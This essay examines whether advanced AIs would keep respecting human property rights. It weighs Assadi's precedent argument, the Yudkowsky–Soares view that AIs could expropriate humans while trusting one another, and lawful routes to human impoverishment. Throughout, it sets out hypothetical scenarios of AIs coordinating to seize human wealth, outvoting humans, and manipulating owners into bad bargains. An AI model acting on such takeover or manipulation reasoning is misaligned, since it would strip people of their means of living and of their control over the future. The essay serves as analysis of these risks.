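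That leaves a rule that protects all AIs and no humans. Assadi observes that most ways of dividing the world into two camps never lead to war, and that AIs could just as well form coalitions with humans, or against other AIs. He finds the values of current models closer to his own than those of the average human. He thinks treating AIs as slaves would make the line between humans and AIs dangerous. Slave revolts have ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the death of all the French there. Giving AIs legal rights early would make the line less conspicuous. But these are mainly reasons to expect no war between humans and AIs, and AIs that controlled the legislature could exclude humans without a war.

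### Cutting out only the useless

Filan proposed another rule, under which AIs protect everyone who does useful work and take from everyone who doesn't. Less capable AIs would be safe under this rule while they still had jobs.

Assadi answered with an example of three grades of AI, A, B and C, ranked from weakest to best, all of which have work to do. One day the A AIs will probably become obsolete. Like the humans, they will then own what they have saved but produce nothing. If they had helped to establish a norm that owners who produce nothing lose their property, they would lose their own. Assadi compared them to people who plan to retire, who would be harmed by a norm that those who do not work shall not eat.

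This answer assumes that AI keeps improving after humans have become obsolete. Filan thought that plausible but noted that progress might end, and the best AIs would then have no successors to fear. Assadi replied that changes in the economy could still make them less useful, just as a toy maker loses out when children move on to the next fad. Assadi also anticipated the objection that upgrades could keep AIs useful indefinitely, and asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan answered that engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains did not evolve to be.

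Assadi gives a different reason why AIs that feel sure of never becoming obsolete might not rob humans. Suppose, as Filan did, that the best AIs make up 60 per cent of the workforce and weaker ones the other 40 per cent. If the best AIs rob humans, the weaker ones may conclude that they are next and stop work or demand higher wages. The best AIs could then lose more from the lost work or higher wages than they gain from the robbery.

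Filan objected that the strongest AIs could destroy weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska could not turn the land into more Americans. Assadi replied that weaker AIs that saw an attack coming could wreck their own computers, leaving nothing to steal. Assadi also argued that if small, cheap models are always best for repetitive work, the victors would just have to build new ones. This second reply shows that the victors would gain no labour from the attack, but they would still have the old models' savings, and the new models would start with none.

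The argument is also hard to extend from the obsolete A AIs to humans. Fear of obsolescence gives the A AIs a strong reason to oppose Filan's rule against useless owners, but no such reason to oppose a rule that protects every AI for life, working or retired, and leaves humans out.

### What the AIs must have to lose

Assadi's argument also requires AIs to own enough to worry about losing it. A commenter on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* thought AIs probably couldn't earn more than subsistence wages without laws or very strong norms. Copying an AI costs little compared with raising a child, so competition among copies could push an AI's wage down to the cost of running it, leaving it no savings to protect.

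A second part of Assadi's proposal could make this worse. If AIs may keep their wages, companies can recover the cost of training them only by building AIs that want to hand the money over. Assadi counts this as an advantage because it would make alignment profitable. But an AI that gives away all its wages saves nothing, so it has little more to lose from expropriation than an AI without rights. In conversation with Filan, he suggested a compromise in which the company takes only a fixed portion of the wages or a stake in the AI. This would leave AIs with savings, provided their wages exceeded their running costs.

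Assadi accepts that this protection depends on further conditions. Takeoff must be gradual, and AIs must enter the existing legal system while they still need it. There must be many kinds of AI at different levels of ability, and they must not hate humans. He admits that property rights would do little to protect humans from an AI that saw them as Andrew Jackson saw American Indians, whose land Jackson took in breach of earlier agreements.

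Filan worried that one robbery might set off others. Each AI might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to take human property, but once one had begun, the rest would have less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would start is about 63 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but said AIs might police one another because each would want to preserve the system. The policing would have to work from the first offence, because it is meant to prevent the loss of trust that would otherwise follow.

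Assadi puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or a closely coordinated society of them, very quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. The estimate covers only outcomes that severe, not every way humans could lose property. Assadi expects AIs to end up controlling most of the world's property in any case, through higher wages and investment. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them.

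Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which Barnett cofounded. The company sells simulated training tasks to leading AI labs and earns more when they develop AI faster, so both men have a professional stake in the subject. That is a reason for caution about their probability estimates, which rest largely on personal judgement, but it doesn't affect whether the steps of the precedent argument hold.

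### The evidence from War Communism

Assadi's main historical evidence that attacks on property ruin economies is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned farm produce and suppressed private trade, and their 1919 programme promised steps towards abolishing money. Trotsky recalled Lenin predicting that their state would be the greatest in the world within half a year. Instead, according to figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two thirds. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

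We can't tell from these numbers how much of the catastrophe came from the attack on property. Russia had just fought in the First World War and was in the middle of a civil war, as Assadi mentions, and wars take workers into armies and cut cities off from food and fuel whatever the law of property. Assadi doesn't say how far output had fallen before the confiscations or how regions outside Bolshevik control fared, and we would need both to separate the causes. Lenin's retreat is somewhat better evidence, because a government that wanted to abolish property gave up the attempt within a few years.

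Even if confiscation caused the whole collapse, the Bolsheviks took from people who were working as well as from landlords and shareholders. A peasant who expects the state to take the surplus has little reason to grow one, whatever has happened to the landlord. The landlords and shareholders of 1917 were the closest match to human rentiers in an AI economy, and the figures do not isolate the effect on output of robbing only them. The shareholder in the chip factory cannot respond to robbery by working less, because she was not working before.

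AIs that took property only from humans would keep their own money, markets and courts. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to humans, who have kept property law without extending it to the dodo. Byrnes made the same objection to Barnett below *Consider granting AIs freedom*. If AIs do not care about humans, an agreement to take everything from humans alone could leave every AI better off, and very competent AIs would presumably manage to reach one. Assadi has to reply that AIs could not trust one another to stop at humans. War Communism does not test that reply, because the Bolsheviks attacked private ownership in general and left no large class of owners who could feel safe.

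## The view that AIs would keep property among themselves and take it from humans

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that AIs could take everything humans own while keeping firm property norms with one another. In their view, an AI that saw others seize human land would have little reason to fear that they would take from AIs next, and AIs could trust one another as much as before.

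### A bargain between two AIs

Two AIs, each strong enough to hurt the other, could agree on who owns what and not touch each other's property without first negotiating a trade. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this agreement does not require the AIs to recognize most of the Earth as belonging to humans, if humans could not put up much of a fight. Doing so would deprive both AIs of land and materials, and it would not protect either of them from the other.

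Suppose two AIs each own 10 of the world's 100 units of resources and humans own the other 80. If the AIs respect everyone's property, each keeps 10. If they respect only each other's property and split what humans own, each has 50. The robbery might make each AI less sure of the other, but each would still gain on average unless the robbery created a risk of more than 80 per cent that it would later lose all 50. The AIs have much less to gain if humans own less. If each AI already had 49 units and humans had 2, any added risk above 2 per cent of losing everything would leave each AI worse off on average.

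Yudkowsky and Soares have something like the first case in mind. They describe respect for human property titles as a "joint hallucination" in which slow, stupid primates control almost everything on Earth, and they expect that all AIs would much rather take the property. The second case is closer to the future Assadi expects, in which AIs come to own most property.

Calling property a "hallucination" proves less than it seems to. A woman in Oslo who owns part of a Chilean mine may never have seen it and could not defend it. She owns it because other people are willing to treat it as partly hers. An AI that owned a distant factory could be in much the same position, so AIs would have to keep up some such pretences for one another. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that AIs could stop honoring human property claims without weakening their own.

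Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of a farmer who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. His neighbours do not conclude that he is a thief, and they go on lending him tools, because how he treats hens is no evidence of how he treats people. An AI could likewise be ruthless towards humans and scrupulous towards other AIs without contradiction. They add that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds, in which case they would not need to guess one another's intentions from how they treat humans.

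But hens have never legally owned their eggs. In the scenario that Filan and Assadi discussed, human and AI property titles are recorded in the same registers, and the same courts have enforced both for decades. A closer parallel would be a village whose land register listed the hen as the owner of the barn. A neighbour who saw the farmer tear out that page would learn that the farmer is willing to remove owners from the register, though the neighbour might still feel sure that the farmer would do this only to hens.

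### What humans grant to animals

Filan raised a standard objection with Assadi, which is that examples like Alaska only involve humans dealing with other humans. According to this objection, a better guide to how AIs would treat humans is how humans treat tigers, whose land they take and which they put in cages.

Humans keep strict property rules among themselves, sending one another to prison for stealing cars and going to court over the position of a fence. But a developer who buys a field pays its owner and owes nothing to the moles that live in it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only legal protections animals have, such as the very limited laws on pets and ecosystems, reflect human values and taste. They add that until fairly recently humans did not even respect the property of people from other cultures.

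*On Owning Galaxies* suggests that AIs might develop their own system for recognizing one another's property, and that humans would not be part of it. It compares human contracts to the marks dogs leave on trees to claim territory, which people ignore when deciding who owns a garden.

The protections that humans give animals out of sympathy also differ in kind from property rights. A law against cruelty limits what an owner may do to a horse, but the horse still owns nothing. A nature reserve protects the animals in it for as long as humans choose to keep it, and the animals cannot sell it, lease it or sue when the government redraws the boundary. *AI Rights for Human Safety* makes a similar distinction for AIs. It argues that the right not to be needlessly harmed, which humans have granted to some animals, would do little to keep the peace, unlike the economic rights that the law already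 gives corporations.

Property law can cover entities that are not human, such as corporations. Humans gave corporations property rights because it suited humans, who own the corporations. They had no comparable reason to give property rights to animals such as hens.

If AIs treated people as considerate humans treat animals, they might forbid cruelty, set land aside and supply food, all without letting people own anything. Even AIs that cared about people might not let them keep their property. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that there is no reason why an AI that cared about humanity's interests would preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when superintelligence arrived. The shareholder in the chip factory might then live comfortably after losing her shares, and someone who never had any shares might be better off than under a strict rule against theft. But both would depend on the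 AIs' continued goodwill, and property norms were meant to protect people even without that goodwill.

### A city that belongs to mice

Humans would enter an AI economy with legal title to nearly everything, unlike moles and tigers, which never held title to anything. Yudkowsky and Soares account for this in a thought experiment where someone founds a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require people to use it for the mice's benefit. The mice are ordinary animals that don't think like people, but they make all the big decisions, for instance by running over a board with different options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey.

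Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would end up with almost all the power in this city, and that its later laws would no longer leave most of the property with the mice. They argue that one can predict this without knowing when the revolution would come or what government would follow, because the city starts so far from any equilibrium. They grant that such predictions are never certain.

The change might begin with a resident putting cheese on the option he preferred, so that the mice voted for it. They might soon approve a long lease of their best land at a token rent, even if nobody hated mice or broke the law.

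The mice are in a weaker position than human rentiers would be, because they cannot read a lease or notice that the rent is too low. They also have to govern the city, while a rentier only needs those who govern to respect her ownership. A shareholder who understands her accounts and can complain to a court is harder to cheat than a mouse, as long as the court takes her complaint seriously.

The human residents also have no reason to see the mice's losses as a warning, because none of them will ever be a mouse. If some residents expected to turn into mice when they grew old, they would want the mice's titles to be secure. Assadi's weakest AIs expect to become obsolete, but they do not expect to become human, so they do not have this reason to protect human property.

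### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that AIs would deal with humans often remark that humans don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing worth buying, and that people could simply take it if they did. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue into narrow cracks. People could not get these services by killing the ants, because the ants must be alive to do the work.

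Grace roughly estimates what ant labour would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about 3 dollars' worth of sugar. She raises the price to 5 dollars because the ants might want more than subsistence. A colony of meat ants can carry off about 70 grams of a carcass in a day, and she guesses that a day's crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a bread roll of about 50 grams. A colony might therefore sweep the cafeteria for 5 dollars a day, while light cleaning by a human costs about 35 dollars an hour. These are guesses, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that both ants and humans could gain from the trade.

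Grace concludes that the obstacle to trading with ants is communication, because people cannot tell ants what they want done or offer them something in return. Ants may also be unable to understand a bargain, or to remember one they made five minutes ago. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle. Humans would not need to understand an AI's most advanced ideas either, since very simple deals can be worth making. People and ants would both gain, for example, if people could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house.

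Assadi applied the same reasoning to mosquitoes, which people could offer artificial blood in return for not biting them. Filan was less sure that communication set humans apart. He suggested that a far more capable AI might see humans as creatures that have joint-stock companies but cannot grasp any better way to organise an economy. Explaining a job to humans would be laborious, and the jobs worth doing might be too complex for them. Assadi again answered with the example of the ice-cream seller, who does business alongside Amazon without understanding it.

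Filan also asked how likely it was that language and trade were the last great leap in the ability to cooperate, since it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every important method. But he noted that further leaps might help Assadi's case. If many lie ahead, today's best AIs have to worry about successors that will regard them as they regard humans. The worst case for humans is that exactly one leap remains and every AI makes it, which Filan also thought unlikely. He could not say what the next leap would be, but suggested that AIs might run accurate simulations of one another. Assadi thought it would be useful to test a business partner in a thousand simulated situations to see whether he would commit fraud, and that digital copies of human minds could take part too.

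Grace concedes that her argument weakens as AIs improve. Ants can do many things that people cannot, but AIs will probably be able to do everything people can, and humans will then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans. Even ants with a contract to clean a cafeteria might lose it to a robot that swept the floor for 3 dollars.

She also considers the objection that creatures who cannot communicate are just one kind of useless creature, so how people treat ants does show how the powerful treat the useless. She finds this "sort of right", but answers that even an unskilled creature that understands speech can sometimes offer something, because it can move out of the way when asked.

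### Pigs and the rule against killing

Assadi also replies that animals cannot take part in a reciprocal rule. Filan tested this with a very simple rule, "don't kill me", which Filan thought animals have some grasp of. If rules protected every creature that could understand them, people would not slaughter pigs.

Assadi answered that animals do not keep this rule. Hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and chickens refrain only because they are too weak. Filan objected that the precedent argument had never depended on how the victim behaves. AIs are supposed to spare humans because they fear what stronger AIs might do to them later. By the same logic, humans should spare pigs for fear of setting a bad example to AIs. Assadi admitted that this was not happening.

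Reciprocity may still matter if the established rule protects everyone who keeps it. Killing a pig would not break that rule, but robbing a law-abiding human would, so the robbery would alarm other law-abiding agents more. However, if, as Assadi said of chickens, a creature that is harmless only because it is weak does not count as keeping the rule, AIs might ask whether humans are peaceful only because they are weak. They could look at how humans behaved when humans were stronger, including how they treated pigs.

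Assadi gave two further reasons why pigs are a poor guide. Humans kill pigs because pigs are unusually good to eat, whereas an AI that merely wanted raw materials would have no such interest in human bodies. Human bodies also contain only a tiny part of the matter that humans control. These points give people some reason to worry less about being killed, but not about being robbed, because they imply that nearly everything worth taking from humans is their property. Filan added that people need some of that property to stay alive.

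Assadi's other reason was that AIs will know from the start that more capable AIs are likely to follow them, whereas most people have never considered that AIs might one day judge how humans treated weaker creatures. Filan replied that people who work on AI risk have considered this and most of them still eat meat, though he believed vegetarianism was more common among them than in the general population. Assadi said that perhaps the argument should make him a vegetarian again.

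The diet of AI researchers is weak evidence either way, because one person who gives up pork bears the whole burden and has almost no effect on how AIs will treat humanity. By contrast, Assadi argues that AIs that might rob humans have more immediate worries, because the weaker AIs who work for them could respond at once by going on strike or asking for higher wages.

The slaughter of pigs has a similar audience in other humans. They know it happens every day, but it doesn't make them afraid of the butcher or less willing to work for the farmer. This is because the line between people and pigs is clear, and nobody expects to be treated like a pig. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, provided that AIs would see the line between themselves and humans as equally firm.

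Assadi suggested that humans might respect a norm against violence towards animals if animals already followed one among themselves. He mentioned religious traditions that look forward to a time when animals stop eating one another, but said this might not be evidence. Animals with such a norm would at least be a closer analogy to humans living with AIs than real animals are, because humans already have property norms.

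### Why people take the ants' land

People do not hire ants because they cannot communicate with them, but that does not explain why people build houses on anthills. A builder wants the ground and can take it without the ants' help or agreement. If he could talk to the ants, he might tell them to leave, which would save him the cost of poison. Grace gives a deal like this, in which the ants leave and people agree not to kill them, as an example of how little understanding trade requires. The ants would be much better off than if they were poisoned, but they would still lose their nest, just as a human landowner offered the same deal by AIs would have his land taken.

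Grace observes that people who use force against ants can get little more than their dirt and some tiny mouthfuls of food. That is a good reason to prefer trade when labour is worth much more than land. But human rentiers' labour is worth nothing to AIs, while their land and factories may be worth a great deal, so an AI could get almost everything they have to offer by force.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky makes the general point that no theorem guarantees that trade is always more profitable than taking the other party's land or sunlight, though he wishes it were.

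The usual theory of trade also assumes that each side can refuse to trade, which working horses could not do. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this with a dictator of England who conquers Portugal, its trading partner in David Ricardo's classic example. The dictator would still have reason to assign each country the work that suited it best, but whether the Portuguese did well would depend on his preferences. Gains from trade can protect people only if their ownership of property and of themselves is already secure, so those gains cannot be what secures it.

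Part of the comparison with animals still holds after Grace's reply, because it shows that a group can have strict property rules for its members and none for outsiders. Humans have had property rights among themselves for thousands of years while taking land from animals, without coming to doubt one another's rights as a result. Being able to talk would not have saved the ants' land, and people's foresight would have saved it only if they had expected to be treated like ants themselves.

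The comparison is a much weaker guide to what happens to owners who already belong to the property system. Assadi told Filan that less sophisticated parties keep the rights they can understand, but only if both sides started out in the same system of property. Apart from the mice in the imaginary city, no animal has met that condition. Humans would meet it if AIs had spent decades using human courts and contracts. To take humans' land, the AIs would then have to cancel titles that they had themselves bought, sold and borrowed against.

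## The view that humans would lose their property by lawful means

AIs could leave humans poor without cancelling anyone's title to property. The shareholder in the chip factory might keep all her shares and win every court case, yet still become unable to pay for food and electricity. On this view, the threat to her comes from taxes, new share issues, rising prices, bad bargains and new statutes, all of which today's law allows.

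### What economists assume about property

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Jan Kulveit (2026) criticises economists who model a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) but take secure property for granted. He points out that ownership is often a row in a database that a state or company maintains. That row protects the owner only while the state can notice violations, has the force to stop them and wants to act as a neutral enforcer. Economists who assume secure property are therefore also assuming something about who governs.

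Kulveit also shows how quickly a forecast becomes less likely as it relies on more such assumptions. Suppose it relies on ten, any one of which could reverse the result, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. But assumptions about property, courts and government probably hold or fail together, which would make the chance a good deal higher.

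An economist who works on the subject agreed with Kulveit in the comments, and blamed academic journals for favouring small changes in familiar models. Another reader asked which conclusions fail, since predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking share of income for labour seem to survive even if AIs own and consume things. Kulveit named two targets, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Trammell's work on capital in the 22nd century. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand and one in a hundred, without showing a calculation. The reader has a point about growth, since a forecast of output doesn't depend on who owns the robots. But ownership matters for a forecast that today's owners and their heirs will collect the income.

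### Why owners might lose their share

Beren Millidge expects humans who enter an AI economy owning everything to decline much as landowners did after the Industrial Revolution began, even if the state goes on protecting their property. Before then, small landowning classes held most of the capital in nearly every society and controlled its politics. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, even though they seemed well placed to profit from the huge investments that factories, canals and railways needed.

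Owners can fall behind when the most profitable kind of capital changes. Farmland gave a steady return, but factories earned far more, and their owners could keep building new ones. In an AI economy, the best returns might come from computing power or from something nobody has invented yet. Humans could try to own a slice of everything, as people now do with index funds, but those funds hold established companies, and much of the growth goes to new ones. A successful new firm may also fund its expansion from profits and never need outside investors.

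Owners also struggle to charge the full price for something they don't understand. A landlord who knew that a field would yield 100 pounds beyond what the tenant needed to live on could ask for nearly all of it. If a manufacturer expected to make 1,000 pounds on the same field, and the landlord asked for 120, the manufacturer would keep 880. AIs could build up savings in this way if they knew more than human investors. They would also run the companies, and managers usually have more control over a business than its scattered shareholders.

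Small losses of this kind compound. If the original owners capture 99 per cent of the new wealth in each round of growth, and each round produces far more wealth than existed before, they hold half of all wealth after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks they would probably capture less than 50 per cent each round. At 50 per cent, their share of all wealth falls below a thousandth after ten rounds. The arithmetic assumes that wealth passes from humans to AIs and never returns.

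Other writers predict that shares of wealth would become fixed. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises this argument from the blog No Set Gauge. If AI did all the work and everyone had equally good AI advisers, everyone would earn the same return, so nobody could overtake anyone else. But AIs that earned wages and saved them would still increase their share of wealth relative to humans, as wage earners once did relative to the aristocracy. Humans would keep their share only if competition kept AI wages close to running costs, and such low wages would also weaken the precedent argument.

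Suppose the woman owns 1 per cent of the chip factory, and the company dilutes her stake by increasing its number of shares by a tenth each year. If buyers pay full value for the new shares, her percentage falls but her holding keeps its value. If the board gives the shares to AI managers who add nothing in return, she loses about 9 per cent of her holding's value each year, and after 24 years she owns a tenth of 1 per cent. Courts can stop boards that dilute small shareholders on purpose, but companies routinely pay managers in shares, and a judge would struggle to tell whether a superhuman manager's work was worth the shares.

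### What happened to the British peerage

British records allow a check of Millidge's comparison. In 1700 farmland made up three fifths of all wealth in Britain, according to *How Land Property Is Tied To Inequality* (Murray 2014). Land of every kind is still more than half of the country's net worth, the New Statesman reports, but far less of it is farmland. Families who owned only farmland would have seen their share of national wealth fall sharply.

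Most peers seem to have avoided this. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, found official valuations of the estates of 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years. The average estate was worth about 11.9 million pounds in 2018 prices. They found no decline in aristocratic wealth until after the First World War, whereas historians had traced the decline to the farming slump of the 1870s. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, farmland lost almost two thirds of its value while peers' estates grew. Many peers had probably moved their money out of farming by then, which is the switch that Millidge thinks owners find so hard.

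The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that in later years the average fell from a peak of more than 20 million pounds early in the twentieth century to about 5 million after the Second World War, then recovered to nearly 15 million in the decade after 2008. Only the richest peers shared in the recovery. The median peer still died a millionaire in every decade, and Bond and Morton found small estates among the poorest but hardly any evidence of penniless lords.

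The peers' decline was part of a general decline of the rich. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Britons owned about 70 per cent of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 per cent in the early 1980s. Taxes appear to have caused much of the decline. Parliament doubled the top rate of inheritance tax from 20 to 40 per cent in 1920, and average estates were nearly 10 million pounds smaller among peers who came into their titles from that year on. Some of this difference was not a real loss, since peers could avoid the tax by giving wealth away early or putting it in trusts, which the valuations leave out.

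British history therefore gives more reason to fear taxation than to fear being outgrown in the market. But the figures probably overstate how well the old landed families did. Nearly a quarter of the peers have no valuation, in some cases perhaps because they died with too little to need one, and the sample includes rich men who had only recently received titles. British nobles were also treated better than those in France and Russia, where many aristocrats lost their land in revolutions and some were killed.

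Wealth has lasted in other English families too. Clark and Cummins (2014) tracked families with rare surnames from 1858 to 2012 and found that the wealth of ancestors and descendants was correlated even five generations apart. They estimate that families pass on 0.70 to 0.75 of their advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, in each generation. At 0.72, a family ten times as rich as average could expect to be about five times as rich after one generation and about one and a half times as rich after five. Unlike humans in a fully automated economy, these families could fall back on jobs when their investments failed.

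### Losing a share and losing the means to live

Millidge thinks humans would probably live much better than people do now, even as their share shrank, at least for the decades or centuries of the transition. In the same way, a minor heir with a country house today has medicine and travel that no medieval lord could buy.

Barnett, who borrowed the comparison for his account of peaceful disempowerment, answers that such a loss of share need not be bad. He argues that aristocrats might have delayed industrialisation and held on to power for a few more decades, but they were individuals, and keeping other groups out of power was not always in their interest. He also thinks that AIs with sophisticated minds would deserve a say over the future, as human children do when they grow up. One reader asked whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever took over. Barnett could be right about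 AIs' moral claims and still be too hopeful about whether humans could pay their bills, which is a separate question.

Whether a falling share leads to poverty depends on what people need to buy. Suppose humans begin with half of all wealth and end with a thousandth of it, while total wealth grows 10,000 times. They become 20 times as rich. If machines can make food, medicine and clothing at a constant price, humans can buy 20 times as much of each. But nobody can make much more land, and its price tends to rise with total income. If land costs 10,000 times as much, humans can afford only a five-hundredth as much land as they could at the start.

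A person needs energy and some land, or at least something grown or built on it. The same fall in her share could therefore leave her rich in manufactured goods but unable to afford a place to live. People who already own their homes don't have to buy land at the new price, so it matters what people own when prices begin to rise.

### A fund that runs out

Suppose a woman has 1 million pounds in a fund that earns 5 per cent a year. She rents a small flat and buys food and power, all of which cost her 20,000 pounds in the first year. The fund earns about two and a half times that. But AIs want the same land and energy, so her costs rise by 8 per cent a year. She pays for each year at its start, and the rest stays invested. After n years the fund holds

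1,700,000 × 1.05ⁿ − 700,000 × 1.08ⁿ pounds.

The first term starts out larger, but the second grows faster and must eventually overtake it.

| Years passed | Money in the fund | Cost of the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1,000,000 | £20,000 |
| 10 | £1,258,000 | £43,000 |
| 20 | £1,248,000 | £93,000 |
| 30 | £303,000 | £201,000 |
| 31 | £107,000 | £217,000 |

The fund grows for 15 years, to about 1.31 million pounds, so she might well think she is safe. It covers her costs in full for 31 years and runs out halfway through the 32nd. A fund that started at 10 million pounds would last about 97 years, and each further tenfold increase would add only about 82 more. With her original million and the same 5 per cent return, the fund would last forever only if her costs rose by no more than 2.9 per cent a year.

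If land gains 8 per cent a year and also pays rent, however, this investor should sell the fund and buy land. Other investors would do the same until the returns on land and other assets moved closer together. She runs out of money only if something keeps her in the slower-growing investment, such as bad advice, a law that bars humans from the better ones, or new kinds of capital that their AI owners have no need to sell. If she owned her flat and the solar panels that powered it, rising prices would hardly affect her until she had to pay tax on the flat and panels.

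### Taxes set by an AI electorate

In a country with 8 billion human voters and 8 trillion AI voters, humans would cast about one vote in a thousand. If humans owned most of the land and AIs owned most of the machines, the AI majority could vote to tax away the whole rental value of land, as the nineteenth-century American reformer Henry George proposed. The law would be the same for everyone. But a person's flat takes up space that could hold several hundred racks of computers, and if the tax were based on what a data centre would pay for the site, the owner would have to pay that amount every year or sell. If the state then divided the revenue equally among all voters, humans would together get back about a thousandth of it.

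Many economists like land taxes because the amount of land is fixed, so taxing it doesn't discourage production. For the same reason, a land tax would be a convenient way to take from people who live on rent. AIs whose wages and machines remained untaxed would have no reason to work less. AIs that had bought a lot of land would vote against the tax, so humans would be safer the more widely AIs owned land. A tax on matter, including the carbon in human bodies, would make it expensive to be alive, but it would also fall on the AIs' hardware. An AI majority that wanted to shift the tax burden to humans would do better to tax something that humans own and AIs mostly don't.

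All this assumes that AIs can vote. A state might well deny them the vote, because an AI that can copy itself could create its own supporters. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks that welfare states would give part of the AIs' output to people who no longer worked. But British landowners once controlled the vote, and a Parliament full of them began to extend it in 1832. Hereditary peers kept seats in the House of Lords for much longer. According to the House of Lords Library, an Act of 1999 removed most of them but let up to 92 stay, and an Act of March 2026 removed the rest. Their seats did not prevent the top rate of inheritance tax from doubling in 1920.

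AIs might also shape the law without voting, by advising ministers, drafting bills and paying for campaigns. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that if AI replaces human labour, society has less incentive to care about humans. A government that raises nearly all its revenue from AI firms loses little if its human citizens are unhappy, unless they can vote it out.

### Bad bargains

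Humans could also sign their property away. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* argues that even an AI that formally respected property could find a legally binding way to get people to give it up, because humans would be far too stupid to trade with it as equals. Even small losses would add up. After about 34 years, an owner who loses an extra 2 per cent of her wealth each year to clever fees and unfavourable contracts has half of what she would otherwise have had.

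Kulveit compares humans in this position to a five-year-old dealing with her parents, who know far more about the world than she does and can also change what she wants, often just by pointing something out. An AI might persuade a landowner that she had always wanted to exchange her land for something else, and she would sign gladly. Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect human minds from some kinds of influence, as it protects children. One reader replied that liberal societies already have such rules, such as those on addiction, and remain mostly liberal.

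Such protection could itself take away people's control of their property. Courts already appoint guardians for adults who cannot manage their own affairs. If judges came to measure competence against AIs, an amended statute could put all human wealth in the hands of AI trustees, who would decide how much each owner could spend. People would still legally own their property, and the trustees might even manage it better than they could. But owners could no longer sell it, refuse a deal or move their money elsewhere.

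The obvious defence for a human owner is an AI adviser that works for her. A reader of Millidge's essay argued that if people learned to build loyal AIs as capable as any others, human owners would have no disadvantage in information and would probably keep most of the capital. It would be as if the aristocrats of 1800 had owned a fixed share of the world's industrialists, all loyal to them. Such advisers would protect owners from bad bargains and from most of the losses that Millidge describes. They would not protect owners from a land tax, which well-advised owners must pay too. This defence also depends on alignment, which property norms were supposed to make less necessary.

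### Whether today's shares would still count

*On Owning Galaxies* is named after a belief Lermen finds absurd, that shares in today's AI companies will one day buy their owners galaxies. In the discussion below it, he objected to the beliefs that a future society would divide up resources according to today's wealth and AI shares, and that this was likely enough for people to worry about now. He did not deny that such a society might divide up resources somehow.

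The blogger Scott Alexander, whom the essay had tentatively counted among the believers, replied that this outcome was at least possible. Companies train AIs to follow a written specification, whose requirements include serving users and obeying national law. If that method kept working as AIs became superhuman, officials would ask their AIs how to get through the transition safely, and the new order would develop from the existing one. Money could stay valuable partly because the people in charge would be rich, and partly because nobody would have had time to replace the system.

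Other readers doubted that ordinary shareholders would benefit. The directors and engineers who write the specification would have direct influence over what the AIs valued, while a pension fund with a few shares would have none. Alexander's account therefore makes it more plausible that some property would survive than that everyone's would. It also applies only to AIs that follow their instructions. If they later drifted from them, they might still obey the law, but they would have their own interests in how the law changed.

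### Pensioners, heirs and other people who do not work

Hanson and Patel both compared humans in an AI economy to retirees, who keep what they own though they no longer work. Retirees' property is safe for several reasons, few of which would apply to humans among AIs.

Pensioners vote, often in larger proportions than the young, but voting would protect humans only for as long as AIs could not outvote them. Pensioners also have children, who would have to support them if the state took their savings. AIs would not have to support humans who lost their property, though some might be fond of humans because of how people trained them. Nearly every worker also hopes to grow old and wants pensions to be secure by then. AIs that expected to become obsolete could similarly want security for themselves without wanting it for humans.

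A fourth protection, which might last longer, would be for AIs to keep their savings in the same funds as humans. Pension funds own the same shares and bonds as other investors, so a tax on those assets also reduces workers' savings. Similarly, a tax on funds that AIs shared with humans would cost the AIs money, though a tax on assets owned mostly by humans would not.

Children and disabled people who do no paid work are in much the same position as pensioners. Children have parents and will later work themselves. Disabled people have relatives, and anyone might become disabled. People who live on inherited wealth are a closer match for human rentiers. Few voters are heirs to a fortune or expect to become one, and heirs keep what they have mainly because the law doesn't require owners to work.

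British peers were heirs of this kind, and in the twentieth century Parliament treated them very differently from pensioners. The 1909 budget raised taxes on the rich partly to pay for the new old-age pensions, and by 1950 the top rate of inheritance tax had reached 80 per cent. Most peers still stayed rich, partly because the tax came due only when an owner died and families had years to arrange their affairs. The owner of the flat would not have that time, because a land tax would come due every year.

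## Whether rules made for mutual advantage can cover those who contribute nothing

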